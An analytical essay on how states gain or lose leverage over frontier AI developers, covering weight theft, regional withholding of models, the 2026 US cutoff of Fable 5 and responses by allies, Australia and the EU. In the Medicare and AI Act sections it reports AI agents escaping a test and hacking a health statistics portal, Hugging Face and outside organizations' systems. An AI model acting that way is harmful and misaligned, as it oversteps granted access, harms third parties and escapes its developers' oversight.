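| 2 years | 20 months ahead | 17–18 months ahead | 13% |

A frozen copy of a model loses its advantage faster at some tasks than at others. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 48 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 to Fable 5's 88.0 on command-line tasks, but only 58.3 to 66.1 on operating a computer through its screen. Someone with a frozen copy of Fable 5 would have lost its advantage on command-line tasks within seven weeks, but kept it for longer on operating a computer.

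Several things can keep the copy useful for longer. If the developer hasn't released the copied model to the public, open models will take longer to match it. The state's own engineers can train the copy further on government data and connect it to new tools. And a better Chinese model matters little if a military won't put it on a classified network.

An old copy of a model may be good enough for routine office work for years, but a military needs newer ones because its opponents' models keep improving. This is why the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic still had leverage over the Pentagon through updates. The threat to withhold an update is weak in the first month and much stronger by the sixth, unless the government has found another supplier by then, as the Pentagon did.

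In 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 in one evening because they could only access it remotely. Any government that buys a closed model for important work therefore has good reason to ask for a copy on its own machines. A developer that supplies a copy can no longer cut the customer off immediately, and it may also lose the ability to see how the customer uses the model, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

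### If someone steals the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers, about the theft of model weights. A thief avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. The study gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and leading models have become far more expensive since. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run them and a description of the model's structure, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy for misuse, and nobody can make the thief give it back.

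Stealing a model differs from seizing a data center because the developer still has everything it had before. It can keep serving its customers and may not know about the theft. A state that steals a model in secret can use it but can't easily use it as a bargaining chip, since a threat would reveal the theft. But the state can take a much harder line in a dispute over access to the same model.

A public leak has wider effects, because it gives every government and customer a better alternative to a deal with the developer. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta spread online in March 2023, and Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the models with selected outsiders, and there is no sign of government involvement in either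 leak.

A stolen copy of the weights becomes outdated just as a lawful one does, so know-how may be the better thing to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing a developer's methods could save a competitor years of work. An engineer can give away an important idea in a short conversation, whereas weights take up terabytes, so a developer can notice them being transferred out. The weights can also reveal some of the methods.

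The danger of theft also gives developers a reason to work more closely with their home state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services might require government help, with official vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. A developer that accepts this help will be safer from foreign spies, but its government will know much more about its staff and work, and the company will find it even harder to leave.

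### Refusing to serve China

Anthropic had long kept its services out of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports. In September 2025 it also excluded companies anywhere that were more than half owned by companies from such countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars and describes Anthropic as the first major American AI company to publicly exclude customers based on their ownership.

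In July 2024, OpenAI blocked access from China to its service for software developers. Chinese AI companies quickly offered the affected customers discounts and help with switching, so the block gave OpenAI's competitors some business.

These exclusions were meant to keep American models away from Chinese companies. They were not bargaining threats, because neither company was asking the Chinese government for anything. The exclusions only partly succeeded. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based companies had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bans may still have made the distillation slower and more expensive.

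Giving up the revenue did not earn Anthropic goodwill in Washington. Less than six months after the ownership rule, Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

### Holding models back from Europe

Withholding looks more like bargaining when a company objects to a region's laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. His threat was hard to believe because leaving would probably have cost OpenAI far more than complying.

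OpenAI has delayed some products in the EU, including a new ChatGPT voice feature that it released first in the US in the fall of 2024. Reports attributed the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection unclear because the ban covers only workplaces and schools. OpenAI released the feature across the EU on October 22 without any change in the law.

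Meta was more stubborn. In July 2024 it announced that it would release a version of its Llama model that could handle images and sound, "but not in the EU". TechInformed quotes its complaint about the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The text-only version remained available there. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* links the decision to a dispute with data protection authorities, which were stopping Meta from training on Europeans' data.

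Meta began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after regulators clarified the rules. It is unclear whether withholding Llama contributed to this. European companies could use open models from Mistral or Alibaba instead, so they had little reason to lobby for Meta. People outside Europe could also download and copy the files Meta was withholding, so the license was the main barrier to using them in Europe.

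Withholding of this kind was never very common, and it seems to be fading. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Euronews (2026), developers released at least 11 percent of them later in the EU than in the US, or never released them in the EU. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that developers have more reason to sell everywhere than they did as research organizations, and that European regulators have clarified their data protection rules.

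Europeans missed out on several models that developers gave only to selected organizations, including Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 for computer security. In June they also lost access to Fable 5 because of a US government order. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe.

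## What can a state do if it neither hosts nor supplies the developer?

Most governments are only market states, with no frontier data centers or chip factories to bargain with. Brazil and Canada were in the same position toward X and Meta, but those disputes are an imperfect guide to disputes with AI developers. Blocking an AI model is likely to harm a country's own companies more than blocking a platform would, and the US showed in June 2026 that a developer's home state can cut off the service first.

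Companies use models to write software and answer customers. If a government blocks the best models, its companies have to use worse ones while their foreign competitors keep using the best.

The developer may also lose less from being blocked than a platform would. Serving an extra user costs a social network almost nothing, so when Brazil blocked X, the company lost income and saved very little. Serving an AI model's users takes scarce chips. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, notes that in March 2026 Anthropic limited its paying customers' use at peak hours because it was short of capacity. A developer in that position could use a blocked country's share of the chips to serve customers elsewhere and lose hardly any revenue.

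### How allies reacted to the June cutoff

The US export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to both allies and adversaries. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they would rather lift the ban for everyone than for one ally. They lifted it for everyone at the end of June.

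Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the country needed more "sovereign AI capability", meaning AI that Britain controls. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model that the US switched off, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals or companies can have depended on it.

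The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Anthropic could not restore access by itself, so EU officials negotiated with the White House (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). Earlier in June the EU had arranged for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos, but on July 1 it was still hoping to get access.

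Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, blamed nobody but said that "it is never a good idea to have one option," according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, also compared the situation to the 2008 crisis.

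France's official advisory council on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, gave a longer response on June 15. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the shutdown as proof that the US has a "kill switch" for American services, and cites smaller cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The council wanted governments to favor European suppliers and reserve computing power for European developers. It also suggested recruiting foreign engineers at American companies who were affected by Trump's restrictions.

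Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the US to lift the controls, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. The experts argued that the ban made software flaws harder to find and repair, and that Anthropic's models were only slightly better than rivals anyone could still use. The Fund draws a more cautious lesson than the French council. It calls full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal" and proposes a permanent forum where the US and Europe could settle such disputes.

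The allies' complaints probably did little to end the ban. Howard Lutnick settled with Anthropic, and the published terms promised the allies nothing.

### What governments actually did

At the G7 summit in mid-June, French president Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving allies access to the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the idea was also put to Lutnick. Other governments pointed to plans for their own technology, but most of these plans predated the ban. For example, *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) described Canada's strategy a week before the ban.

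| Measure | When it began | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's "AI for All" strategy | June 4, before the ban | Published strategy |
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | Before the ban | Existing fund |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | June | Proposal, with negotiations still to come in mid-July |
| "Trusted partners" access | Mid-June, after the ban | Proposal; in early July the EU and US were still planning a wider technology dialogue |
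| France's domestic intelligence agency drops Palantir for a French company, ChapsVision | June | Decision to change supplier |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July, after the ban | Plan for better testing and secure access to models |

Only the French intelligence agency's decision directly moved business away from an American company, Palantir, which sells data software, not frontier models. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason. Private companies seem to have moved faster. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said they were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American companies that offered open-weight models.

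### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's dispute with OpenAI concerned a break-in by the company's software. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament in November. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took some unpublished data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

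OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company told the Australian government on September 10, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived, which was 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the government was responsible for the last nine.

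Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was "completely unacceptable", though he called its direct effects minor. By late September the government was considering mandatory breach reporting, and data center approvals were under closer scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security staff. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures to control its agents.

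On November 10 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalize developers that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one for a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this crime if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

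The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted for the June breach. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

Blocking ChatGPT would not have protected the portal. The agent was internal, so Australians could not use it, and it reached the portal over the internet, as any foreign hacker could. A block would only have punished OpenAI and the Australians who use its products.

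This also distinguishes the dispute from the one over news payments in 2021, when Facebook could avoid the law by removing news. OpenAI can't avoid a law against hacking by leaving Australia, because its agents could still break into Australian servers from abroad. Leaving would, however, make it harder for Australia to collect a fine. For now, reporting breaches promptly would cost the company far less than losing its Australian customers, so it will probably comply.

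### The EU's powers under the AI Act

The EU has a much larger market than Australia, and its law is already in force. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine.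 In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Regnier said this publicly in September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

The EU has postponed other parts of the act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

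The EU can threaten a developer with a larger fine if it bases the fine on worldwide revenue rather than European sales. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion, 80 times the fine Italy tried to impose on OpenAI. That is 15 percent of the developer's annual EU sales, so it would rather pay than leave. A recall is a weaker threat because European customers would also lose the model.

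The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

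Lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a developer's duties begin with the main training run, long before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar, told her there was no consensus, since the act, like a product safety law, is built around putting products on the market. If the exemption applies, the act has a large gap, because the agent that hacked Medicare was also internal.

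Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, sees a practical problem with withdrawing a model, because the developer can say it has already shut the model down and moved to another. The AI Office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited by Lawfare recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

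The EU is also asking Washington for access to American models while it investigates American developers. The US could try to trade that access for an end to the investigations, as it made Canada's Online News Act a trade issue. Regnier told reporters in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

### Purchasing, alliances and testing

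Governments are large customers, and several could agree on common conditions for buying AI, as Shamir suggests for "middle powers" such as France, Britain, Japan and India. The effect would probably be modest at first. In his view, European public administrations do not yet rely heavily on American models, so a cutoff would do them limited harm, but losing their business would not hurt developers much either.

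A market state could gain more by joining with states that supply the chip industry. Shamir and the German Marshall Fund both name the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These states also depend on the US, however, so they would find it hard to use their position against it. In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains. They evidently did not make joining conditional on getting the model back.

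Developers also want the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This may be one reason Britain got access to Mythos before the EU did. But the institute's work is mainly useful to Anthropic, and the US government, which has its own testing body, made the decision in June. It did not exempt Britain despite the institute's expertise.

Shamir also wants Europe to build data centers and rent them to American developers, who would then have more to lose from a break with Europe. A reader of his article replied that Lutnick's order also covered foreigners working inside American companies, so the location of the servers made no difference. The French council thinks data centers in France might help in negotiations but could not prevent a cutoff. Both objections seem right about a sudden order, but Shamir's proposal would work more slowly,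 by giving American companies a reason to lobby against future orders.

### Becoming less dependent

A government that cannot prevent a cutoff can try to make it less damaging. One proposal, from Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is an agreement that guarantees access and includes running the models in Europe, joint safety testing and emergency procedures that don't abruptly exclude allies. The strongest objection is that a developer can't promise to disobey its government. Only a promise from the US government would help, and a president who thought a model dangerous could break it. Ginis and colleagues accept that the agreement would last only if keeping it was in the Americans' interest.

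Using several suppliers is easier. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* recommends software that sends each task to the model that suits it and can switch to another if that model becomes unavailable. Companies adopted this approach to save money. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2024 that sending easier questions to a cheaper model could cut costs by more than 85 percent on general tasks, with a 5 percent loss in performance. Siemens, Renault and Orange have said that using American, Chinese and European models helps them avoid relying on one provider.

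In June this worked well for anyone who could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the US could restrict several American developers at once, and within two weeks it had persuaded OpenAI to limit its next model to approved customers. So at least one supplier has to be outside the US.

Hosting an open-weight model solves that problem. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and many European governments will not use them for sensitive work. They are also furthest behind in hacking, where a cutoff would hurt most. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require the most sensitive work to run on European technology, which, as Res Publica points out, could also leave that work with weaker cyber defenses.

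The most ambitious proposal is to build a national or European frontier model. Ginis and colleagues think a competitive one is impossible, because the leading developers use their best models to build better ones and so widen their lead, and because a government that keeps its models from foreigners is unlikely to sell them the chips they need to catch up. Europe has just under 5 percent of the world's large AI chip clusters, compared with about 74 percent in the US, and its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity. Shamir adds that Meta is investing $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defense budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic.

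Shamir nevertheless thinks Europe will need its own models in the long run and should start now, while also working with American companies. The French council agrees, because relying on either American or Chinese models leaves Europe exposed. A European model could be a useful fallback without being the best in the world, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far fewer chips. But Europe's strongest developer, Mistral, is behind the Chinese developers too.

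The case for a national model depends on how long governments expect a cutoff to last. Suppose a country would lose €10 million a day with no frontier model, but only €2 million a day with a good open-weight model in reserve. An 18-day cutoff would then cost €180 million without the reserve and €36 million with it. A national model as good as the frontier model would save the remaining €2 million a day, so each €1 billion spent on it would take 500 days of cutoffs to recover.

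Most countries would do better to prepare a fallback from existing models than to build a national one. However, the daily loss would grow in a long cutoff if the open model fell further behind, and a national model would bring other benefits, such as jobs and exports. The EU has the resources to consider more than a fallback, but its own model would probably still need American chips.
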